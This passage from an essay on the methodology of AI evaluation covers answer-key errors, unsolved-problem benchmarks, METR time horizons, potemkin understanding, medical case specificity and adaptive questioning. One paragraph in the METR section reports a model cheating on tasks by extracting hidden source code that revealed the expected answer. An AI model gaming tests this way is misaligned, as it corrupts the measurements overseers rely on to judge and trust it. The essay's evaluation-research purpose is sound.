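Trying questions on models before accepting them makes this worse. An examiner who wants hard questions will keep the drafts on which a strong model's answer disagrees with the key. That removes the easy questions and keeps nearly all the faulty ones. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 drafts have a wrong key and that the model never reproduces the mistake:

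| Sound drafts the model solves | Sound questions kept | Faulty questions kept | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 80% | 190 | 50 | 21% |
| 95% | 48 | 50 | 51% |

The question writers have the same 5% error rate in every row, but as the model improves, their errors come to spoil half of the finished test. Checking the answer keys of the surviving questions therefore becomes more valuable as models get stronger, and it takes less work than checking every draft.

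However, rechecking only the questions where the model and the answer key disagree introduces its own bias. If both have the same wrong answer, nobody rechecks the question, and the model's answer still counts as correct. Corrections therefore mostly raise scores. A fair check would also include a random sample of the answers that matched the key.

Rechecking the answer keys also shows the examiner whether she lacks reliable answers or hard questions. If the keys are wrong on most of the questions the best model missed, she lacks reliable answers, and more questions from the same authors will bring more of the same errors. If the keys are right and the model misses hardly any questions, she needs harder ones. FrontierMath had both problems in turn. Epoch AI repaired its keys in June, and by September there were almost no problems left that the models couldn't solve.

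### Problems that nobody has solved

An examiner who needs very hard questions can use problems that people have tried and failed to solve instead of inventing new ones. No model can have memorised the solutions, and the examiner does not have to supply them, but correct answers are difficult to recognise.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* Open Problems collection avoids this problem by including only problems whose solutions a computer can check. One asks for a polynomial of degree 23 with a particular symmetry. A program can quickly test any polynomial a model proposes, but nobody knows how to find one that works. The pilot release had 14 problems, and their contributors guessed that the best-placed mathematician would need from a few weeks to ten years for an even chance of solving one.

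Such problems are still expensive. Someone has to write the checking program, and Epoch AI charges for access to these programs to help pay for new problems. A solved problem also drops out of the collection, because later models could look up the answer. Requiring that a program can check the result also excludes a lot of mathematics, including most work that builds new theory.

Some of the problems may have no solution. Epoch AI aimed for problems that the contributor thought at least 80% likely to be solvable as stated, though mathematicians who gave figures between 50% and 80% were often very unsure. Solving one is clearly an achievement, but an examiner can't infer much from a single failure. The collection is better suited to estimating how often AI makes breakthroughs. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes this as supplying a "denominator", since the public hears about the successes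 but rarely about how many problems the models attempted.

In September 2026 Epoch AI added a larger set. From the 652 unsolved problems on his website about Paul Erdős's questions, the mathematician Thomas Bloom picked 68 that he thought were both significant and difficult. Models had to write their solutions in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify proofs. Each model got one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that, of five models, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%) and the other four solved none.

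Solving even two was remarkable, but a test this hard can fail to separate models, just as a saturated one does. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored zero, so their scores don't show which is better at mathematics.

The score also depended on the spending limit. GPT-6 Astra solved three more of the problems in further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups. Each of these solutions cost more than $300, the most expensive cost $1,384, and all the attempts together cost over $220,000. The model solved one of the three problems in two of four attempts and each of the other two in one of three attempts, so a single failed attempt is weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem.

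Requiring Lean proofs makes marking reliable, but it gives the model a second task, which is translating its argument into Lean. When an OpenAI model resolved another Erdős problem, about distances between points in a plane, its written proof filled 18 pages. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that nobody had yet put into Lean. A model might therefore find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it.

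Outside mathematics, computers can rarely check the answer. Nie and colleagues' UQ project, which took unanswered questions from the Stack Exchange network, shows that finding hard questions can take little effort, but that much work remains afterwards. Simple rules did most of the sorting, reducing three million questions to 33,916. They kept only questions that were at least two years old, had no answers, and had enough views and votes to suggest that people cared about them.

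Language models then did a second round. GPT-4o answered each question, and another model, o4-mini, estimated how likely the answer was to be correct, whether an expert could solve the problem, and whether the question was clear and had an objective answer. This left 7,685 questions, from which human reviewers chose the final 500. o4-mini's estimate of GPT-4o's chance of being right fell from 51.2% to 14.1% over the second round. This measure of difficulty relies on one model's estimates of whether another's answers are correct, which are easy to obtain but could count an unusual correct answer as wrong.

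Nie and colleagues could replace solved questions with others from the thousands left over, but they could not directly measure how well their automatic screen worked on the unsolved ones. They tested it mainly on Humanity's Last Exam, which has an answer key, and found that its performance carried over to 30 Stack Exchange questions with known answers. The best model's answers passed the screen on 15% of the unsolved questions, but that figure is a poor estimate of how many it solved, because most of the answers that people could later judge were wrong.

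### Tasks measured in human hours

METR's tasks come closer to a shortage of hard questions alone, because a computer can mark them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's main measure, the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it has an even chance of completing, where length means the time a skilled person would need. In the formula that METR uses, h is the model's horizon and t is the human time for a task:

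P(success) = logistic(β(log h − log t))

This closely resembles the two-parameter model from item response theory, with human time as the measure of difficulty. The difference is that each AI model has its own slope, β, while in item response theory each question has its own slope, called discrimination. To estimate a horizon well, METR needs tasks that the AI model completes about half the time, which for strong models are tasks that take people many hours.

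The January 2026 overhaul, Time Horizon 1.1, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Three weeks later METR added a result for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December to February, already called the new set "nearly saturated". By May, METR could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only five of the 228 tasks were that long.

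| Model and task set | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper limit ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, original tasks | 4.8 hours | 1.8–21 hours | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Time Horizon 1.1 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Time Horizon 1.1 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Time Horizon 1.1 | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours | 3.4 |

The two rows for Opus 4.5 come close to a direct test of whether hard tasks or the model's opacity limited the estimate. METR gave the same model more long tasks, learned nothing new about its internals, and nearly halved the ratio of the upper limit to the estimate. METR also changed the software that runs the tasks, but its comparisons suggest that this made little difference. So a shortage of hard tasks was limiting the precision of that estimate. Opus 4.6 was no more opaque than Opus 4.5 in any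 way that affects the calculation, but its interval was much wider because too few of the tasks were hard enough for it.

When few tasks are hard enough, small changes in which tasks are included have large effects on the results. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and leaving them out reduced Opus 4.6's time horizon from 12 hours to just over 7. Nearly all of that drop came from removing a handful of machine-learning research tasks on which the model did especially well.

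METR also found that better performance could lower a model's estimated time horizon. When it changed the data so that Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it reaches 50% success at a longer task length. Adding more tasks that the model fails about half the time would make this effect much smaller.

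### The cost of timing people

A long task needs a scoring method and a measure of how long it takes people. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them the same instructions as the models, and takes the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks of 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and, by one informal estimate, cost more than a million dollars.

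METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 and relied on estimates for the rest. By its own analysis, 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true time. A task listed at 16 hours could easily take 5, and the longest tasks are the most likely to be overestimated, because overestimating a task's length moves it up the list.

Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for the systems as tasks taking 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

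The overall trend is more robust than the results for individual models. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in how long tasks take humans through the whole calculation. The confidence intervals for individual models widened by 14%, but the doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation. An examiner can therefore use rougher tasks to measure how fast AI is improving than to decide whether a particular model is safe to release.

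More tasks would not have solved every problem. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts. Here the examiner has to know how the model got its answer, and longer tasks might only give the model more opportunities to cheat. METR identified these cases from the model's behavior, without examining its weights.

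In November 2026 METR updated the measure again, adding more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people much longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that, with these tasks included, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In their account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still judge that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

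If horizons keep doubling at that rate, they will grow about tenfold in a year, and so will the human hours needed to time each new task. Hiring more people doesn't shorten a single attempt, because one person has to work through the whole task. METR and Epoch AI jointly built a set of longer programming tasks, and models had partly saturated it before it was finished.

### Questions written to order

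A program that writes questions at a chosen difficulty would avoid much of this cost. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) proposes using one in an adaptive test to write a suitable question when the question bank has none.

They began by calibrating more than 78,000 existing questions from 22 datasets, using the answers of 183 models. For this they used the Rasch model, a simpler relative of the two-parameter model in which every question has the same discrimination:

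P(correct) = logistic(θ − b)

On answers held back from the calibration, the fitted model assigned a higher probability of being correct to a correct answer than to an incorrect one 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Truong and colleagues then trained a second model to predict a question's difficulty from its text alone, which let them train a generator that writes questions at a requested difficulty.

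The generator can be only as accurate as the predictor that guides it. A question with a predicted difficulty of 2 may prove much easier when models answer it. An examiner can check for this by testing a model whose ability she knows. If she requests 40 questions whose difficulty equals that ability, the model should get about 20 right, and a result outside the range of 14 to 26 would suggest that the generator had not produced the difficulty she requested. If the model got 32 right, for example, the questions would be about 1.4 units too easy on average.

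That check stops working where hard questions are scarcest. The predictor was trained on questions that existing models had answered, so it must extrapolate to judge a harder question, and there is no stronger model of known ability on which to test that question. The new questions also need correct answer keys. A subtle mistake in a machine-written key would make a question look harder than it is, so the examiner might mistake faulty questions for the generator's best ones.

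A generator of this kind should therefore be most useful for filling gaps in the middle of a question bank. The AI-drafted medical questions in Hong Kong were also aimed at a familiar level, and reviewers could tell when a draft was wrong. The evidence is less encouraging at the frontier. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its staff score them. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful, although designing a whole evaluation is harder than writing one question.

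## Why a few answers can vouch for a person but perhaps not for a model

An examiner has to infer from a few answers how the model would do on everything she didn't ask. Teachers make the same inference when they credit a student with understanding a concept because he can define it and solve two or three problems correctly. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that the inference works for people because they misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. If models misunderstand concepts in other ways, a test that is adequate for people may not be for models.

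### Keystone questions

Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will make the same mistake in every haiku, so a single attempt will expose it.

Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation of a concept as a way of classifying every possible example as valid or invalid. Only one interpretation is correct. A keystone set is a minimal set of examples that nobody with a human misconception would classify entirely correctly. If a model classifies the whole keystone set correctly but has the wrong interpretation, its understanding is "potemkin", after the fake villages of Russian legend. Each example it gets wrong is called a potemkin.

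Suppose the physician describes 20 patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke, and asks whether each of them needs a blood thinner. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sets of yes-or-no answers. After three correct answers, 2¹⁷ = 131,072 sets are still possible, and only one of those is right about all the other 17 patients. Exactly half of them give the fourth patient the drug. Unless the physician has reason to think some sets are more likely than others, she can't infer anything about the fourth answer from the first three.

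With students she does have a reason. Suppose only seven misconceptions about this subject ever occur, such as the belief that patients whose atrial fibrillation comes and goes don't need the drug. With the correct interpretation, that makes eight. Three yes-or-no answers can form eight patterns, so she can tell all eight interpretations apart by asking about three well-chosen patients. She may need more questions, though. If each misconception changed the answer for only one patient, and a different patient each time, she would need seven questions to rule them all out.

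Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that keystone sets are valid for models if models can misinterpret a concept only in the ways people do. But a short test would still work if models' misconceptions were quite unlike human ones, as long as they were few and the examiner knew what they were. She might learn them by studying the mistakes of earlier models. The model must also interpret the concept consistently. If it judges the same patient differently from one conversation to the next, no set of three questions can identify what it believes.

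### Defining a concept and using it

To measure how often models have potemkin understanding, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven of them on 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias. They treated a correct definition as the keystone. The models gave one 94.2% of the time. The table shows how often they then failed to use a concept they had defined correctly.

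| Task | Reported failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classify: decide whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Generate: write an example that meets set constraints | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit: change an example so that it fits, or no longer fits | 0.40 | 40% |

The first two columns of figures differ for classification because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate there. Guessing would get half of those answers right, so doubling makes 1 equal to chance. In one case, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote a verse that didn't follow it, and then recognised that the words didn't rhyme.

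A teacher would usually want to see a student apply a concept as well as define it. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore simulated larger keystone sets, which required a correct definition and several correct classifications. They then checked whether a model that passed could answer ten further questions about the same concept. The larger sets brought "only modest performance gains". This result should worry the physician most, because she would also add a few more questions.

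But some of the failures may have other causes. The generation tasks added constraints that have little to do with the concept being tested. For Pareto optimality, a model had to produce a three-by-three payoff table with a specified number of optimal outcomes and no repeated figures, and someone who understands the idea could easily make a mistake doing that. About four-fifths of the editing answers came from game theory, so the overall editing rate mostly reflects that subject.

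The measured error rate also depends on the answer key. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, misclassified about 9% of the game theory examples but 41% of the examples of psychological bias. The right answers in game theory can be calculated. For the biases, the key was the majority opinion of three psychologists on whether the writer of a Reddit post showed, for instance, "naive cynicism", and a careful reader could disagree with it.

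*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, raises the more basic objection that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study had no human comparison group to show how often. The post's author still doubts that people would fail 20–30% of the time. (That range is too low for two of the tasks, because the post halves all three failure rates although Mancoridis and colleagues had doubled only the one for classification.) The study shows that a correct definition is weak evidence that a model can apply a concept, but without human results it can't show that the same definition from a person would be much stronger evidence.

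Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether the models' interpretations were stable. They had nine models write examples and counterexamples of each concept, then showed each model its own work in a new conversation and asked whether each item fit the concept. GPT-4o's judgments contradicted its earlier answers about 32% of the time, compared with about 2% for the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Models this consistent are better candidates for a short test, provided someone can find out which misconceptions they have. The physician could run the same check on a newer model without an answer key.

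### Models from 2026

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, put similar questions to newer models, using puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The standard test asks for one new output grid. Beger and colleagues added five other uses of the same rule:

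- writing a program that carries it out
- judging whether five new pairs follow it
- inventing a new pair
- repairing a faulty pair
- working backwards from an output to a possible input

On 400 public puzzles, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 got 84–89% of the standard questions right. But these three and two Chinese models each passed all five additional tests on only 21–58% of the puzzles. Gemini and Claude were close on the standard question, but Gemini passed all five additional tests on 58% of the puzzles and Claude on 38%.

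Part of this drop is arithmetic. If a model passed each test 85% of the time and its results were independent, it would pass all five on only 44% of the puzzles. Every model passed all five more often than it would have if its results were independent, by 7 to 19 points on the public puzzles. So a model that can use a rule in one way is more likely to be able to use it in another, though this could be because some puzzles are easier than others.

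Beger and colleagues then took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed everything, leaving out those with trivially simple rules, and tested it on ten new versions of each. It failed at least one version of 15 puzzles. Yet the programs it had originally written were sound, and their results didn't change when the researchers checked them on up to 10,000 more grids, so the model had stated the rule correctly and still misapplied it.

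They also report that when a model's program was right and another of its answers was wrong, the two agreed only 21% of the time on the public puzzles. They take this as direct evidence of potemkin understanding, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because a correct program and a wrong answer would disagree almost by definition. The figure does rule out the explanation that the model was consistently applying a mistaken rule.

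Many of these failures look like slips. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were the same in both. Most of the models ran at low reasoning effort, and each test was in a new conversation, so the model had to work out the rule again every time. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) has a similar result for the small model Qwen3.5-27B, which solved at least one of ten questions on 93% of its tasks but all ten on only 23%. A model that understood every rule but slipped on 13.5% of its answers would also get all ten right about 23% of the time.

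An examiner needs different questions to detect slips and misconceptions. Slips can occur anywhere, so a modest number of questions on any part of the concept gives a fair estimate of how common they are. A misconception may affect only one kind of case, so she could ask any number of questions about other kinds without finding it.

Varying the type of question might help with this. Beger and colleagues exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials when they tested GPT-5.4 in five different ways, compared with 20.2% when they repeated a single type of test five times. They therefore recommend breadth over repetition, but nearly all of the advantage depends on one of the five tests, which asks for a new pair. Without that test, the figures are 15.0% and 14.4%.

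### Sampling at random

An examiner who can't assume anything about a model's misconceptions can still use random sampling. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a model that scores 95% on a random sample of questions should score about 95% on another sample from the same source, however strange its mistakes are.

The amount of testing needed depends on how rare a fault the examiner wants to find. Under Srivastava's formula, the examiner needs about 3/ε random questions for a 95% chance of seeing a fault at least once, where ε is the fraction of cases in which the model goes wrong. The last column assumes the physician can check twelve answers an hour.

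| How often the model goes wrong | Random questions needed | Time to check the answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 case in 10 | about 30 | 2.5 hours |
| 1 case in 100 | about 300 | 25 hours |
| 1 case in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 250 hours |
| 1 case in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 2,500 hours |

A model that goes wrong in one case in five has about a 7% chance of answering all twelve of the physician's questions correctly in her single hour. With a few days of random sampling, she can find out whether a model is broadly competent, but she is unlikely to have the budget to detect an error that harms one patient in 10,000.

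The questions also have to come from the right source. A random sample of exam questions predicts performance on exam questions, but the physician needs to predict performance on the patients in her clinic, who have several illnesses at once and describe them badly. She would have to draw cases from her own records and work out the right answer to each.

An examiner who knows where to look needs far fewer questions. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has both atrial fibrillation and a recent brain haemorrhage, and the model gives bad advice on a third of such patients. Finding the fault by sampling from all patients would take about 9,000 questions. Sampling only from patients with both conditions would take eight. The physician would examine a junior doctor this way, going straight to the difficult combinations, and it works on a model too if its weak spots are where she expects them. It doesn't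 help with a fault that appears only in response to a trigger she would never think to try.

### How far one case vouches for a doctor

Medical educators have spent decades checking whether a few answers are enough to judge a person, and their results are discouraging. In the 1960s they began testing clinical reasoning with simulated patients on paper. According to *Assessment in the context of problem-based learning* (van der Vleuten and Schuwirth, 2019), a student's scores on different patients correlated at only about 0.1 to 0.2. Researchers have since found the same pattern in almost every kind of medical examination and call it content specificity or case specificity.

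A final examination for intensive-care specialists in Australia and New Zealand gives an idea of how much a person's marks can vary from case to case. Each candidate examines two real patients for 20 minutes each, and a different pair of senior doctors marks each case. Hoffman, Swanson and colleagues (2024), in *The reliability of the College of Intensive Care Medicine*, analysed 592 of these cases. The two examiners' marks for the same case correlated at 0.91, though the examiners had discussed the candidate before settling their marks. Candidates' marks on their two cases correlated at 0.30.

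Generalisability theory, a branch of psychometrics, turns such results into an estimate of how long a test should be. It splits the variation in marks into a part due to real differences between candidates and parts due to the case, the examiner and other error. Here the candidates accounted for 25% of the variation and the cases for 63%. Reliability is the share of the variation in final scores that reflects real differences between candidates. With one examiner per case and n cases, it is

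reliability = 25 / (25 + 75/n)

Two cases give a reliability of 0.40, and a second examiner raises that only to 0.42. The usual standard for an important examination is 0.80. With two examiners, reaching it would take eleven cases, or 3 hours and 40 minutes with each candidate. *The assessment of professional competence* (van der Vleuten, Schuwirth and colleagues, 2010) likewise puts the minimum at three to four hours of testing. In *Assessing professional competence* (van der Vleuten and Schuwirth, 2005), the oral examination used for comparison had a reliability of 0.50 after one hour, 0.69 after two, 0.82 after four and 0.90 after eight.

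Solomon and Ferenchick, in *Sources of Measurement Error in an ECG Examination*, found the same inconsistency within single concepts. Their result matters because the examinations above cover a whole specialty. If candidates failed one case and passed the next only because the cases involved different concepts, the idea of keystone questions would be intact. Solomon and Ferenchick tested 92 medical students on heart tracings, two for each of four cardiac problems and two normal ones. Almost all the inconsistency was between tracings of the same problem, and hardly any was between problems, even though the teachers had looked for classic examples of each. If students either understood a problem or didn't, their results on its two tracings should have matched. Solomon and Ferenchick called the finding puzzling. Norman, Bordage and colleagues (2006) found something similar in another examination,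 where about 80% of the error came from differences between questions about the same patient.

Students' mistakes are therefore less orderly than Mancoridis and colleagues assume. A student who reads one tracing of atrial fibrillation correctly may well misread the next, much as GPT-5.4 failed new versions of puzzles it had solved. Licensing bodies also don't rely on a few answers. The intensive-care candidates sat eight oral stations after passing a written examination.

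Some of the inconsistency may be measurement error, a possibility that Kreiter and Bergus take seriously in *Case Specificity*. A student might do differently on the same case on another day, but examiners can hardly test this because the student would remember the case. The physician can put the same case to a model twenty times in separate conversations. If it gives the right answer every time for one patient and the wrong answer every time for a similar one, she has found a real gap in what it knows. If its answers vary for both patients, it is unreliable on both, and she can estimate how unreliable. In this respect a model is easier to examine than a person, since a repeated question takes no effort to devise and very little to mark.

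### Regular scores across benchmarks

A model's scores on some tests are good predictors of its scores on others, which might not be expected if models' abilities were as irregular as the potemkin results suggest. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Two factors explained more than 90% of the variation among models on the benchmarks they had in common. Their method, BenchPress, predicts a model's missing scores from the ones it has. Given a model's results on five benchmarks, the median error was 3.93 points.

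The method also worked on 27 models that came out later. Predictions from five scores, using only data that predated each model's release, had a median error of 4.83 points. Half of the predictions missed by more than that, so an examiner who must decide whether a model clears a fixed threshold would still want to run the test. Safety benchmarks appear to be less regular, since Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed three factors to explain 77% of the variation on theirs.

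None of this shows that a model's grasp of any one concept is coherent. A benchmark score is an average over many questions, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos predict averages from other averages. A test might have five questions on each of 100 concepts. One model answers all five correctly on 80 concepts and none on the other 20. Another answers four out of five correctly on every concept. Both score 80%, so BenchPress would treat them identically. But a correct answer from the first model means it will also get the other four questions on that concept right, whereas a correct answer from the second means it will get one of the other four wrong.

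Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that running a benchmark can reveal where a model fails, which a predicted score can't. Their results are more useful to the physician for saving effort. If published scores already tell her roughly how strong a model is, she can use her own questions to find out how far she can trust each correct answer.

She could do this by drawing two of the five questions on each of 50 concepts. The model that answers either all or none of the questions on a concept correctly would get both right or both wrong. The model with a gap in every concept would get one right and one wrong on about 20 of the 50. A real model would probably fall between them, and she could use the number of split pairs to judge whether a few questions per concept are enough. A test with one question on each of 100 concepts would use the same number of questions but could not distinguish the two models.

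## Follow-up questions built on the model's answers

A follow-up question is one that the examiner writes in response to the model's last answer. Even an adaptive test, by contrast, can only choose among questions written in advance.

Suppose the physician describes a patient with atrial fibrillation, and the model recommends dabigatran, a blood thinner that leaves the body mainly through the kidneys. The model doesn't mention kidney function. The physician can now do several things that were hard to plan for:

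- She can test a claim. If the model cited a large trial in support of its choice, she can ask what the trial compared.
- She can ask for a consequence, such as what to do if the patient needs surgery tomorrow. A model that understands how the drug works should be able to say.
- She can check answers against each other. Say the model puts the chance that the patient stops taking the drug this year at 50%, and her chance of a stroke if she stops at 10%. The chance that she stops and has a stroke must then be 5%. If the model gives 8%, at least one of its three figures is wrong, and the physician can tell this without knowing the true risk.

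An examiner could prepare some of these questions in advance, but the list grows quickly. If each answer can go two ways and the best next question depends on which way it went, three rounds take three questions when asked live, but a prepared list needs 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 to cover every path. For ten rounds, the list needs 1,023. But if the same questions are worth asking whatever the model says, follow-ups don't reduce the number of questions needed.

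### Expected information gain

Expected information gain measures how much a question should reduce the examiner's uncertainty, averaged over the answers she might get. The unit is the bit. An examiner who thinks a yes-or-no matter is equally likely to go either way has one bit of uncertainty, and one who is sure has none. In general, if the chance of a yes is p, her uncertainty is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

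Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, use this measure to choose questions. They calculate the gain as

gain = H(answer) − average H(answer, given each hypothesis)

The first term is how unpredictable the answer is now, and the second is how unpredictable it would still be if the examiner knew which hypothesis was true.

The physician considers two hypotheses equally likely. Either the model has learned that dabigatran is dangerous for patients with failing kidneys but didn't mention it, or it hasn't learned this. She could ask an open question, "In which patients would you avoid this drug?", or a leading one, "Is this drug safe if her kidneys are failing?" The chances below are invented. They assume that even a model that hasn't learned of the danger would usually answer "no" to the leading question, because the wording suggests that answer.

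| | Open question | Leading question |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct answer if the model knows | 95% | 100% |
| Chance of a correct answer if it doesn't | 5% | 90% |
| Uncertainty about the answer | 1.000 bits | 0.286 bits |
| Average uncertainty given each hypothesis | 0.286 bits | 0.234 bits |
| Expected information gain | 0.714 bits | 0.052 bits |

The open question distinguishes between the hypotheses almost perfectly and provides nearly fourteen times as much information as the leading question. If the model answers it correctly, the physician can raise her estimate that it knows about the kidneys from 50% to 95%. A correct answer to the leading question would raise her estimate only to 53%.

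A question can have an unpredictable answer and still reveal little. Choudhury and colleagues give the example of a celebrity-guessing game. Whether the celebrity prefers thrash metal to death metal is hard to predict (0.89 bits), but it would be almost as hard to predict if the questioner knew who the celebrity was (0.88 bits), so asking gains only 0.01 bits. Asking whether the celebrity is European gains 0.80 bits. Vague examination questions have the same fault as the metal question, because a model might answer them either way regardless of what it knows.

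The calculation is limited by the examiner's list of hypotheses. If the model accounts for kidney function but uses the wrong cut-off for stopping the drug, both hypotheses are wrong, and a high expected gain won't lead the physician to the error.

### How well language models choose questions

Choudhury and colleagues tested their method on 20 Questions, a game in which a player has 20 yes-or-no questions to identify a hidden target. Before each question, their program prompts a language model to list candidates, then discards any that conflict with earlier answers. The language model then proposes several questions, and the program asks the one with the highest expected gain.

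They ran the game with six language models on 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 objects. On average, the program's success rate was 37.4 percentage points higher than that of the same model simply prompted to ask informative questions. With GPT-4o on animals, the success rate rose from 45% to 93%.

GPT-4o was much better at proposing questions than at choosing among them. When it had to pick the most informative of its own proposals without the calculation, it identified 70% of the animals. Keeping track of earlier answers mattered even more, since success fell to 25% when the program stopped discarding candidates that conflicted with those answers.

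Every method in the comparison used 20 questions, each chosen with the earlier answers available. The results therefore show that well-chosen follow-ups beat badly chosen ones. Choudhury and colleagues did not test a list of 20 questions prepared in advance.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, came much closer to that test. Their evaluation suite, MT-InfoSeek, has 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge, each missing some of the information needed to solve it. A model has to ask for that information and then answer. For most problems, the researchers know exactly which facts are needed, so they can score the model's questions separately from its final answer.

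Models could ask the same total number of questions whether they asked them together in one turn or over several turns. Questions asked together are in effect a prepared list, because the model writes them all before it sees any answer. In logic and gene regulation, models often got more of the required information when they spread the questions out. In school mathematics, though, limiting them to one question per turn often made them stop early and guess.

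This is the best evidence here that follow-ups get more from an equal budget of questions, but the task in MT-InfoSeek differs from an examination because its source gives reliable answers about missing facts. A model under examination may be wrong or contradict itself, and an examiner who builds on a misleading answer can waste the rest of her questions.

Models were also poor at planning what to ask. In logic problems with two missing facts, they guessed too few missing facts about four times as often as too many. No model picked exactly the right facts in more than 40% of those problems, or in more than 20% of problems with three missing facts. Telling them how many facts to ask for helped only a little.

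A bad opening question did less harm. For 12 of 14 models, a useful second question after a useless first one led to success almost as often as a useful first question did, with a difference of less than about five percentage points. Failures late in games of 20 Questions are more worrying for an examiner. Models quickly narrowed the possibilities to a few similar candidates and then often failed to separate them. An automated examiner with the same weakness would soon find out that a model knows some cardiology, but would struggle to tell whether that knowledge was sound or only nearly right.

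### DepthCharge

Sheppert (2026), in *DepthCharge*, describes a program that examines a model by asking about whatever the model brings up. It works as follows:

1. It divides the subject into starting topics. For influenza, these might be its causes, symptoms and types.
2. For each topic it looks for a fact that it can verify. It uses Wikipedia at shallow depths, and professional guidelines and research papers further down.
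3. It writes a question that has this fact as its answer and puts the question to the model.
4. A separate language model checks whether the reply contains the fact.
5. If the reply is correct, the program extracts the concepts that the model mentioned and looks for a more specialised fact about one of them. A model that mentions neuraminidase inhibitors, a class of flu drug, gets a question about neuraminidase inhibitors. A wrong reply ends that line of questioning.
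6. It asks 30 questions at every depth, however many lines are left. Ten surviving lines get three questions each, and a single survivor gets all 30.

The program multiplies the accuracies at every depth so far to get a survival rate, and stops when the rate falls below 20%. The final score, called expected valid depth, is the sum of the survival rates. If a model gets 80% right at the first depth and 50% at each of the next two, its survival rates are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, and its expected valid depth is 1.4.

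Sheppert tested five commercial models, which he doesn't name, on medicine, constitutional law, ancient Rome and quantum computing. Scores ranged from 3.45 for one model on quantum computing to 7.55 for another on medicine, and no model came top in every subject. Questions got harder with depth, as intended:

| Depth | Level of knowledge | Accuracy across models and subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Common | 92–100% |
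| 4–6 | Textbook | 52–84% |
| 7–9 | Professional | 17–77% |

Sheppert points out that expected valid depth varied by more than a factor of two, while overall accuracy varied only from 73% to 87%. The multiplication in the formula could produce that spread by itself. A model with a constant accuracy of 87% would score 5.4, and one with 73% would score 2.3. The wider range is therefore weak evidence that the method separates models better than an ordinary percentage.

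The scores also depend on the settings and on which model marks the answers. The best model scored 2.51 on medicine with one depth at each level of knowledge, 7.55 with three and 12.18 with five. When three language models marked the same 100 answers, all three agreed on only 77. The ranking of the examined models stayed the same whichever of the three did the marking, so Sheppert recommends the method for comparing models, not for certifying a model's accuracy.

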